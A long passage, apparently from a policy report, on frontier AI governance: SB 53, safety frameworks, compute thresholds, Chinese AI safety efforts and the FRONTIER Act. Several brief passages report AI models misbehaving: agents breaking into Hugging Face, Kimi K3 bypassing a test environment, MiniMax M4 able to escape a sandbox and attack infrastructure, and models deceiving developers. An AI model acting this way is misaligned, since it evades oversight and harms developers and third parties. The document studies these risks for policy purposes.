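Newsom's stated reasons for the veto do not explain why he signed SB 53. The new law still uses a threshold of 10^26 operations, which the working group had warned against using as the only test. It adds a revenue threshold, although the group had advised against judging developers by general measures of company size. It gives no more weight than SB 1047 did to whether a model is used in a high-risk setting. The two bills differ most in what they require. Anthropic wrote in its letter of support that SB 53 would formalise practices that it and many other frontier companies already followed. Legislators left out the group's recommendations that would have cost companies more, such as outside evaluation.

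New York's experience supports the same conclusion. Hochul had no comparable working group but reached a similar result by negotiating. This isn't an independent test, since she could copy a California law that the working group had already influenced. Still, her first objection was to the burden on companies, and she removed much the same provisions that California had given up.

The sponsors' influence is easier to see in what these laws cover than in how strict they are. In the month before the veto, Newsom signed more than a dozen bills on specific, known risks of AI. California would therefore have regulated AI without the safety groups, but probably through laws on deepfakes, privacy and similar harms. Few of the people behind those bills would have asked companies to plan for a model that evades their control.

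### Washington's attempts to override the states

President Trump issued an executive order in December 2025 that aimed to limit state regulation of AI, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week later. The order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but a president cannot repeal a state law by himself. Congress can override state laws, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

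California's legislators had prepared for federal action. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and the state may let companies meet its incident-reporting rules by complying with a federal standard that is at least as strict. In *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53*, Lima-Strong (2025) thought the law could become a template for other states if Congress did not intervene. A third state had followed California and New York by September 2026, when the sponsors of three states' laws issued their joint warning. California's law has applied since January 2026, and New York's is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

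## How company safety policies and compute thresholds became law

The EU's Code of Practice and the laws of California and New York rely on safety frameworks and compute thresholds. A safety framework is a developer's written policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model has them. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply. Safety researchers and companies developed the safety framework together in 2023. Within two years California had made it compulsory, but the law left out the promise to stop, which had been the framework's main point. The compute threshold passed into state law unchanged, but by the end of 2026 many leading models fell below it.

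Both histories are examples of co-production. Sheila Jasanoff, a Harvard scholar of science and law who did much to develop the concept, looks for it in the identities people take on, the institutions they build, the language they use for a problem, and the ways they represent the problem, such as numbers and charts.

### A policy written for companies

The general design for a safety framework came largely from ARC Evals, the testing group now called METR. Its *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (September 2023) asks a developer to state which capabilities it can handle safely with its current protections, and at what point it would be too dangerous to continue.

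Suppose a model could guide a would-be terrorist through making a pathogen. The developer would have to prevent any user from getting this help and anyone from stealing the model's weights. If it could not prevent the misuse, it would not deploy the model, even inside the company. If it could not prevent theft, it would stop developing models with this ability until its security improved. METR also wanted outsiders to be able to check that a company was keeping its commitments.

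Paul Christiano, who was then advising the British taskforce, contributed many of the ideas. A week before METR's page appeared, Anthropic had published its own policy, which sorted models into AI Safety Levels loosely based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. According to PC Gamer, the company wrote that under this system it would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. OpenAI followed with a Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind with a Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

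METR designed the idea to appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and to people who thought it too early to worry. If the tests were accurate, development would stop if a model proved dangerous and otherwise continue, so the two groups could agree on a policy without agreeing about the danger. But METR acknowledged that the science was very new and that nobody could be sure of building tests that would catch early warning signs without constant false alarms.

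Some readers worried that governments would treat these policies as a substitute for regulation, or for an immediate pause. In October METR edited the page to say it did not intend them as a substitute for regulation "now or in the future". METR hoped the policies would give the world "practice" for later rules, and that regulators could eventually draw on the companies' experience and hire the people who had run the tests.

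Officials were interested in responsible scaling from the start. METR's page cites a speech by Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, and a press release from a California state senator, both of which discussed it. Before the Bletchley summit, Donelan asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies. The British government also published its own guide to good practice, which began with "responsible capability scaling" and described what a policy should contain for companies that didn't have one.

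### From Seoul to Sacramento

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France. They included China's Zhipu.ai, South Korea's Samsung and Naver, and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates. More companies joined later, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as reproduced in AGORA, turned METR's limits into thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable". It kept a strong form of the pause, under which companies would, "in the extreme", not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. It gave governments a small role, since companies were to set the thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate".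 But each company still decided what was intolerable and could change its approach if it publicly explained why.

The EU Code of Practice, published in July 2025, requires each company that signs it to write a "Safety and Security Framework". The company must sort risks into tiers, usually by what a model can do, and may go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Unlike the Seoul text, the Code lists four risks that every company must assess, generally requires outside evaluators, and gives the AI Office access to the framework.

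Two months later, SB 53 required large developers in California to publish a "frontier AI framework" with thresholds for capabilities that "could pose a catastrophic risk". It held companies to their frameworks much more strongly than the earlier texts did, because a company can be fined for breaking its own framework or making a materially false statement about following it. But the law does not require companies to promise in their frameworks to hold back a dangerous model.

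| Text | Who decides when a model is too dangerous | What happens if safeguards fall short | Legal force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR's design, September 2023 | The developer, with outside criticism | Pause until they improve | None |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | The developer, with some input from governments | No development or deployment, "in the extreme" | None |
| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | The developer, with four compulsory risks and a regulator who can object | No further steps until the risk is acceptable | Voluntary, but a way to meet binding duties |
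| SB 53, September 2025 | The developer | Whatever the developer's framework says | Compulsory, with fines of up to $1 million |

European drafters and California's legislators both started from the companies' safety policies. The European drafters kept the commitment to pause and gave a regulator power to enforce it, while California's legislators required a written policy but not a pause.

### Companies loosen their promises

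METR had anticipated that a cautious company might slow down while reckless rivals rushed ahead, so it suggested an exception. The company could continue development if other companies' work posed an unacceptable risk and it had tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation. But it would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

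Both companies later loosened their safety policies. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework to say it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic went further and removed its commitment to pause. Firstpost reported that the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, called the new version the most significant update to the policy so far. The old version required the company to have protections in place for each level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead includes a safety roadmap, regular risk reports, outside review and recommendations for the whole industry. The reports and reviews may give outsiders more information than they had before, but they do not commit the company to stopping.

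According to thezvi's critical commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who followed Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments. Some concluded that no laboratory's safety promises were worth anything. The complaint has some force even by METR's permissive standard, which would have let a company continue if it announced that its work had become unsafe. Anthropic instead gave up the commitment in advance. But METR had always expected voluntary promises to be insufficient, and Anthropic's reasons match the safety community's belief that competition makes developers less careful.

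California's law, SB 53, would not have prevented such a change. A large developer may revise its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, which is close to what the companies had promised in Seoul. Anthropic still describes its scaling policy as voluntary and wrote a separate framework to comply with SB 53.

A company can still delay a model without having committed to do so in advance. In November 2026 Anthropic delayed its next frontier model by six weeks to improve safeguards against unauthorised hacking. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, might extend the delay in January. Also in November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that control over a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing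 (or required)" to hold it back, which is currently voluntary in the United States.

### The arithmetic of a compute threshold

Legislators need to know which models a law covers before anyone has tested them. Nobody can measure a model's dangerous capabilities before it exists, but a company can estimate in advance how much computation its training will take. For years, models trained with more computation had also been more capable. Large amounts of computation are expensive, so a high threshold exempts small companies and universities.

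For an ordinary language model, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the words or pieces of words that the model reads. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameter takes about four more.

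Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations

That is nearly four times the EU threshold of 10^25, but less than two-fifths of the 10^26 threshold in Biden's order and California's law. Meta would have had to train a model of the same size on about 41 trillion tokens to reach 10^26.

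The two thresholds differ tenfold because officials had different aims. When they chose the figures in late 2023, outsiders estimated that training GPT-4 had taken about 2 × 10^25 operations. The EU's threshold therefore covered the best model of the day, while the American one covered no model known at the time and was meant for the next generation.

The two laws also use their compute thresholds differently. In the EU, passing 10^25 only creates a presumption of systemic risk. A developer can argue that its model does not pose one, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold for other reasons, such as its number of users. The Commission can change the threshold without a new Act. In California, a model below 10^26 is not a "frontier model" however capable it is. Only the legislature can change that definition, although a state agency will recommend updates each year from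 2027.

### When better methods need less computation

Better algorithms, data and training techniques let developers reach the same capabilities with fewer operations, as Epoch AI's *AI software progress* explains. If the computation needed fell by two-thirds each year, a capability that took 10^26 operations in October 2023 would take about 4 × 10^24 three years later, which is below even the European threshold.

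On 4 December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, this figure includes the later stages of training, which SB 53 also counts, so the models fall below California's threshold.

Outsiders had assumed that the models were larger. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the same page, had once guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models took 3 × 10^26 operations to train. He now guessed that they might use about 450 billion parameters for each token and have trained on 60 tokens per parameter, or 27 trillion tokens in all. By the formula, that comes to about 7 × 10^25 operations, which is above the European threshold and below the Californian one. The difference between his guesses also shows how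 much regulators depend on the companies, which usually keep these figures secret. An official with only public information could easily have misjudged whether the models exceeded the Californian threshold.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that relying on the 10^26 FLOP threshold alone had left the Hugging Face breach outside the scope of regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He said Anthropic had called the threshold a starting point when it supported SB 53, and had recommended 10^25 since June 2026. He wanted regulators to consider what models can do and how quickly AI is speeding up research, as well as the size of a single training run.

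A lower threshold can cover too many companies. When a draft federal bill written by Anthropic used 10^25, the investor David Sacks objected that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He has a point, since the progress that lets Anthropic build a leading model with less computation will also let start-ups build more capable models. The right threshold keeps changing, and any fixed number will miss too many dangerous models if it is high or cover too many harmless ones if it is low.

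The threshold still has some use. Nesov noted that Anthropic's statement doesn't rule out that its largest models took more than 10^26 operations, and the most dangerous capabilities may appear in those models first. But backslashN saw a serious problem for proposed international agreements, many of which rely on monitoring large computing clusters. One such proposal, Plan A, calls for publishing improvements in algorithms, on the assumption that inspectors could watch every cluster large enough to exploit them. If smaller clusters are enough, someone could use the published methods in secret.

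Company scientists have started to propose replacements. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before later training. Companies would promise not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the idea on Anthropic's behalf but pointed out that loss does not reflect later training, in which models learn to solve problems and write code.

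Models with similar loss can differ widely in capability. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own index of capabilities. Kaplan also worried that a limit on loss alone would encourage companies to do more later-stage training, which might make models less safe. Anthropic would combine several measures, including how well a model can escape monitoring and how much AI contributes to building its successors, and would let independent evaluators see the work.

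### Who decides what "frontier AI" means?

Companies and governments took up the term "frontier AI" at almost the same time. In July 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and in September Britain put "frontier" in its taskforce's name. At the Seoul summit, the companies defined frontier AI as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". The leading companies' models therefore set the standard, which rises whenever they release a better one.

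California's law replaces this moving standard with a fixed compute threshold, so some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 do not count as frontier models under the law.

Leslie, Ashurst and colleagues raise a more basic objection to the way governments talked about frontier AI in 2023. Officials described a turning point for humanity that could bring great public benefit or irreparable harm, but produced little more than voluntary commitments, non-binding codes and institutes with few powers. This mismatch leads Leslie and colleagues to ask who controls the technology, who sets the agenda for it, who owns the means of producing it, and who gains or suffers from it. They think discussion of unexpected capabilities and safety testing took attention that these questions deserved.

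They are right that safety frameworks do not deal with ownership. A framework can require a company to secure its weights, but none of these texts addresses whether a few companies should hold such models at all. But the argument does not show that the dangers are imaginary, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face regardless of what anyone called them.

Jasanoff's four places help explain how the term became established. "Frontier developer" began as a name companies gave themselves and became a legal identity with duties. AI safety institutes test for many of the capabilities listed in companies' safety frameworks, companies cite those tests when they release models, and laws require the frameworks. The Frontier Model Forum uses the same language as the earlier Seoul text, describing capabilities that would pose "intolerable" risk without enough safeguards. Compute thresholds such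 as 10^26 operations make an uncertain danger look like something officials can measure.

A risk outside this arrangement, such as large-scale discrimination, is at a disadvantage. It has no agreed capability test or threshold, so it can seem too vague to regulate, and governments then have less reason to fund the research that would make it measurable. This is co-production's most useful contribution to explaining the Code's final list, but the concept leaves open whether the companies, the researchers or the states had the most influence.

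### The only tools available, or the companies' own terms?

In 2023 governments had little to use besides the companies' safety frameworks, since only a few companies and testing groups had tried to measure dangerous capabilities. The obvious alternative was to adapt the international risk-management standards used in other high-risk industries. In *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025) compared the two and found the standards more systematic, but often abstract, slow to change and not designed for frontier AI. The frameworks had concrete features that the standards lacked, such as capability thresholds and rules on when to run a test.

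The same comparison shows that the frameworks often did not state how the company defined risk, why it had chosen a particular threshold, or how a test result related to the likelihood and severity of harm. A regulator would need this information to judge whether a company had set its threshold too high. By 2025 legislators could have required it, or set some of the thresholds themselves. California asked companies to describe how they use national and international standards, but let them set their own thresholds.

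SB 53 requires little more than the leading companies were already doing, as Anthropic acknowledged when it endorsed the bill. Lawmakers' choice to stop there is easier to explain by the companies' bargaining power than by a lack of alternatives. The companies had fought SB 1047, which would have legally required them to keep their promise to hold back a dangerous model.

But outsiders wrote some of the terms. The pause was a central part of METR's design, and METR expected outsiders to want higher standards than developers had set for themselves. The European drafters did set higher standards, and Meta refused to sign. Anthropic's proposal to lower the compute threshold is also hard to explain by simple self-interest, since McCandlish expected it to bring more of Anthropic's models under regulation than most rivals'. But a large company can handle the paperwork more easily than a start-up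 can, so the proposal might still help Anthropic against smaller competitors.

The evidence fits a division of influence in which safety researchers supplied the idea that a dangerous capability should trigger a response, governments decided whether to make the response binding, and companies had the most say over what it would be. The companies' influence was greatest where a law referred to their own documents.

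Under Anthropic's draft federal bill, the government could block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). SB 53 uses the same two figures to define a catastrophic risk, but gives California no power to block a release. Although the company was proposing a stronger power than the state had taken, some safety advocates were furious. They argued that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic agreed to revise it, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

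## China: scientists, dialogues and a safety association

In July 2026, President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control", according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). A small group of Chinese scientists and policy advisers had been arguing this since before ChatGPT was released. Regulators have written some of the group's causal beliefs into official documents. But the China AI Safety and Development Association, which the group set up to match the British and American institutes, still had no staff or budget of its own in late 2025.

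China does not fit neatly into Haas's comparison of countries with and without an active epistemic community, because its experts sign the same statements as their Western colleagues but work in a very different political system. No Chinese safety group could sponsor a bill as the Californian groups did, and no private foundation pays for the staff of Chinese legislators. If similar beliefs reached policy anyway, money and campaigning cannot fully explain why they did so elsewhere. This inference is weaker, however, because Chinese officials could see what Britain and the United States were doing and may have been influenced by it.

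### A small group with official posts

Chinese technical experts began to worry about catastrophic risks from AI in the late 2010s, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper based on dozens of interviews. The best known is Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, China's only Turing Award winner, whom Xi Jinping has praised in a public letter. In 2024 Yao told a Shanghai audience that people had found a way to create a far more powerful species, and that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated".

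Others in the group had more experience of government. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, led work in 2019 on AI principles that included controllability. Xue Lan, a policy scholar at Tsinghua, advises the State Council, China's cabinet. In 2021 a science ministry advisory body that he chaired published ethical norms calling for AI to remain under human control. Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, sits on a national committee on AI governance. He also signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI training, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*.

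China's binding rules in those years were mainly meant to control what people could read and see. They covered recommendation algorithms in 2021, deepfakes in 2022 and generative AI in 2023. Human control over AI was a principle, but little law supported it.

The scientists' standing abroad helped them at home. Several signed the extinction statement in May 2023, and China's government joined the Bletchley Declaration that November. Singer and colleagues argue that this made AI safety a legitimate subject for Chinese policy, though it still came second to economic growth. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) reports that by the spring of 2024 Chinese researchers were publishing nearly 15 technical papers a month on frontier AI safety, and traces a large share of them to 11 research groups.

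### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Yao, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, began the International Dialogues on AI Safety in October 2023, just before the Bletchley summit. Diplomats call such meetings "track 2". The participants cannot commit their governments to anything, so they can discuss proposals that an official would need clearance to discuss, and then share the results at home. American and Soviet scientists held similar meetings during the Cold War.

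At the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, 24 experts signed a statement proposing five "red lines" that AI systems should never cross. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #13* lists them as autonomous replication or improvement, power seeking, help with weapons development, cyberattacks and deception. The next day the scientists presented the list to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. Expressing enthusiasm did not commit the officials to anything, but the scientists did make the causal argument to them directly.

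Six months later, China's cyberspace regulator oversaw the release of a safety framework that included loss of control for the first time. The framework did not rule out that a future AI might obtain outside resources, replicate itself, become self-aware and seek power. The Beijing list had included replication and power seeking but not self-awareness, though Chinese researchers were already testing models for "power-seeking" and "self-awareness" that spring. The wording therefore probably came from safety research, perhaps as much from Chinese laboratories as from the dialogues, but the similarity does not show who drafted the passage.

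The participants later met in Venice, Shanghai and London. In Shanghai in July 2025, they discussed evidence that models deceive their developers, and again presented their statement to Chinese officials. In London in April 2026, they turned to misuse. In a statement reproduced in Tsinghua AIR's *防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), they predicted that groups with minimal resources would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. They also wanted a legal compact under which dangerous cyber capabilities would trigger tests and delay a model's release. The statement mentions loss of control only near the end, as one of the risks ahead. Focusing on misuse was shrewd because Washington and Beijing both fear terrorists and criminals, whatever their views on rogue AI.

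The London statement also shows that Chinese members did not always follow their country's industrial interests. Chinese companies lead the world in open-weight models, which anyone can download. In February 2025 Fu defended such models against Bengio's warnings, arguing that openness makes problems easier to find. But Yao and Zhang signed the London statement, which said that delays matter especially for open-weight models because a company cannot recall them.

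Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) says that scientists can make such discussions less political, but warns that governments can co-opt, reframe or blame their expertise. It also says the benefit depends on whether the findings reach policymakers. In China, findings can reach policymakers quickly. Wei Kai, for example, signed the 2025 statement while working at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research body that also helps organise the AI industry's safety commitments. This closeness to the state also makes it hard for an outsider to tell whether someone like Wei is advising the state or speaking for it.

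### An association instead of an agency

After Bletchley, some Chinese experts wanted an institute like the British and American ones. In July 2024 the Communist Party's leaders set a goal of creating an AI safety "supervision and regulation system". They listed it alongside public dangers such as pandemics, but their official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and international relations rather than loss of control. Over the following months several groups bid to become the Chinese institute, and some had websites that already claimed the title. Meanwhile the existing institutes formed their international network without China, as DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) recounts.

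The association launched in February 2025, at a side event of the Paris summit. Eight institutions founded it, according to Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure* (2026):

- Tsinghua University and Peking University
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory
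- the Chinese Academy of Sciences, through its Institute of Automation, where Zeng works
- the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology
- the China Center for Information Industry Development

The last of these surprised Singer and colleagues. It belongs to the industry ministry, coordinates more than 20 organisations, including the semiconductor industry's association, and has done little work on AI. They suggest it might be there to provide administrative support, or to represent development interests against the safety specialists.

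Fu wrote that the association had government support, and an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planner, later confirmed this in public. Nobody has explained the relationship more precisely. A coalition suited the government because officials did not have to choose among rival institutions or give any of them power over Chinese companies. Canada, France and India also built their institutes from existing organisations.

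The association's main job is to represent China abroad. It does not test models itself, although some of its members do. In 2025 its website was only in English. Its English name puts safety before development, and its Chinese name reverses the order. In its founding document, the association calls for early warning thresholds for systems that "may pose catastrophic or existential risks to humans". France and India did not mention such risks when they announced their institutes.

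China could plausibly have discussed AI only at the United Nations, the forum it usually prefers. The founding document keeps the UN at the centre but gives safety institutes a role alongside it. The experts therefore gained a new channel for Chinese diplomacy, but not a regulator. A month after the launch, the United States made that channel harder to use by putting the Beijing Academy on its Entity List, which bars American organisations from trading with the academy or transferring technology to it.

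### Chinese policy through 2026

The cyberspace regulator expanded its framework in September 2025. The new version described a scenario in which an AI's intelligence suddenly leaps and the AI then seizes resources and power, and it added "preventing loss of control" to the governing principles. An expert commentary on the regulator's website linked this principle to threats to human survival. In May 2026 the regulator and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents. Under the guidelines, developers should get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. In August a foreign ministry official said China was speeding up research on a broader AI law.

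Companies were less consistent. In December 2024, 17 of them, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed commitments that closely resembled the Seoul commitments. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that the signatories repeated and slightly extended these in July 2025, but without DeepSeek. None of the Chinese companies that had signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them by then. The Shanghai laboratory did publish a risk management framework and tested Chinese and foreign models against it, using the British institute's Inspect software.

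More companies became cautious as their models improved. In August 2026 the British institute found that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had bypassed one of its test environments. By December, MiniMax was withholding some capabilities of its M4 model from the public release because it had found that the model could escape a sandbox and attack the company's own infrastructure. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reported that DeepSeek published a policy on systemic risk the same month, with stricter requirements for releasing its most advanced models. The EU AI Act also uses the term "systemic risk", so European law may have influenced the policy.

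### Great-power competition or policy entrepreneurs?

Kalish blames great-power competition for the safety community's lack of lasting influence. He finds that Chinese experts took part in official institutions and the state supported AI ethics principles, but policy put ideological conformity and national security first. The content rules of 2021 to 2023 fit this finding well. So does the party's emphasis on growth after DeepSeek's success in January 2025, though that came after the period he studied.

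Singer and colleagues give more credit to policy entrepreneurs, people who use their connections and reputation to push an idea over many years. They call the association a significant victory for the group that had long warned of catastrophe. But they think the government backed it mainly because it wanted a place in global discussions, which is close to Kalish's view. The two accounts differ mostly over what counts as influence. Kalish looks for lasting changes in policy, while Singer and colleagues also count a new platform and a change in what officials are willing to discuss.

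Competition can also help the experts. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group argues, in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, that Chinese leaders treated the safety of large models as a distant concern while their own models lagged, but had more reason to show that they took international worries seriously as those models approached the frontier. Rivalry can also direct attention to the danger from foreign models. In September 2026 the state security minister warned that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos threatened China's infrastructure, and the Global Times dismissed Anthropic's appeal to slow AI development as a "Cold War" tactic.

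State priorities seem to be the better explanation for when Chinese leaders took up the subject and why they have required so little of companies. But they do not explain why a regulator would describe an AI that copies itself and seeks power, since a government worried only about political content or American hackers would not need that scenario.

### Does "safety" mean the same thing?

Xi's words are harder to interpret than the regulator's. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in the same DigiChina forum, says the speech included Xi's first known reference to loss of control specific to AI. But "controllability" is an old theme in Chinese policy, and it can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. She doubts that the speech shows concern about alignment as safety researchers understand it.

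Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, make a broader version of this argument. They collected official AI policy texts from the EU, the United States and China, dated 2023 to 2025, and moved a window of 15 words through each set to see which words appeared near "safety". For China they used *anquan*, which means both safety and security. They scored each pair of words by normalised pointwise mutual information:

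score = log[p(x,y) / (p(x) × p(y))] ÷ −log p(x,y)

Here p(x) and p(y) are the shares of windows that contain each word, and p(x,y) is the share that contains both. A score of 0 means the words appear together as often as they would by chance, and a score of 1 means they only appear together.

| Texts | Word most closely tied to "safety" | Score | Windows containing that word |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
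| EU | Health | 0.52 | 975 |
| United States | Robustness | 0.38 | 15 |
| China | Stability | 0.24 | 135 |

Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments are regulating different things under one name: a product that needs certifying, a system that should perform reliably, and a service that must not disturb social order. If so, agreeing on the word "safety" in a declaration would not help them coordinate.

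The conclusion is stronger than the numbers justify. If the window moves one word at a time, as seems likely from the counts, it passes over each mention of a word 15 times. The American result would then rest on a single mention of "robustness", right beside "safety", the Chinese result on about nine mentions of "stability", and the European result on about 65 mentions of "health". The method also averages over every use of a word, so a loss-of-control scenario in one document would barely affect the result if there were hundreds of references to data security and public order.

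Their argument is still a good warning about declarations such as Bletchley's, which governments can sign while meaning different things. It applies much less to the scientists. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) compared public statements by leading experts in both countries and found that each side worried about AI escaping human control. The Beijing red lines also name particular behaviours, such as a system copying itself without approval, so the signatories had to agree on more than terminology.

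The evidence that China's leaders share this belief still consists mostly of statements. A decision that required a sacrifice would be more convincing, such as a rule that made a Chinese company hold back a model because it might escape control, even if an American rival then got ahead.

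## The US Congress and the 2026 elections: from advice to campaigning

By December 2026 Congress had not passed a law on catastrophic risks from AI, more than three years after senators began holding hearings on how to oversee the technology. But several members had written bills that would let the government block a dangerous model, and one draft would let it limit how fast a company's models improve. The people pressing for such laws mostly testified and gave advice in 2023, but in 2026 their allies spent tens of millions of dollars on elections.

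### Who testified in 2023 and 2024

A subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee held six hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, sorted the 15 hours of testimony into themes and found three assumptions that industry witnesses voiced and senators adopted: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop its development, and that American companies must lead because their technology carries American values.

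Safety researchers shared the first assumption. Stuart Russell told the senators that human-level AI would be worth at least $14 quadrillion. The second worked against them. Russell and Yoshua Bengio had signed the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause. At the hearing where they testified, the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, said he did not think a pause would happen and compared the industry to a gold rush. Yet he accepted the belief about the speed of progress that led some researchers to call for a pause, and thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away.

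Leach attributes the shared assumptions to the industry's influence, though her evidence is mixed. She writes that technology companies supplied most of the 21 witnesses, but her table classes only eight as purely from such companies and three more, including Bengio, as partly from industry. Senators also seem to have held some of these ideas before the hearings. Senator Cory Booker said at the first hearing that nobody could put the AI genie back in the bottle, two hearings before an Nvidia executive used the same image. The table does support the ethics researchers' complaint about access, since it lists only one AI ethics researcher, Margaret Mitchell.

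### The FRONTIER Act

In July 2026 Representatives Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out duties that grow with a company's size:

- Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on it before or at release, and tell the government about critical safety incidents.
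- Companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years, with revenue above $50 million, must also publish and follow a safety framework and undergo an independent audit every year.
- Companies that have spent at least $10 billion, with revenue above $5 billion, must also retain an "independent verification organisation", an outside evaluator that the government licenses and that can see the company's unredacted records at any time.

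An evaluator that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary. The secretary could then suspend work on the model or its use for 45 days based on a preliminary finding, or for a renewable period of 90 days based on a full finding.

Much of this comes from California's SB 53, including the compute threshold and a definition of catastrophic risk that covers a model "evading the control" of its developer or user. The federal bill went further in two ways. It restored the outside audits that California's legislators had removed, and its summary lists loss of control as a reportable incident even if no one is hurt. But under the bill, a company's precautions would have been acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. An evaluator who accepted Russell's $14 quadrillion estimate could have found almost any precautions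 acceptable.

The bill replaced part of an earlier draft after seven weeks of comments from outside groups. According to *Broad Coalition Lauds Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, a press release from Lori Trahan's office, the revision narrowed the draft's override of state laws and sharpened its rules on audits and reporting. The groups that welcomed the changes included Encode, a sponsor of both California bills, and AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing. Advocates therefore probably did change the text, but the press release consists of praise and does not show who asked for what or whose advice the sponsors ignored. *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026), from the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), was less enthusiastic.

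State law remained the main point of dispute. The July version of the bill would have overridden the main parts of the safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, and AVERI wanted those laws to stand until their federal replacements were ready. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party and shows that the House sent the bill to committee on 23 July. Trahan later revised it so that stronger state laws would survive. Obernolte has not formally signed on to the new version, but *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Trahan is still talking to him.

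### The Senate draft and its rivals

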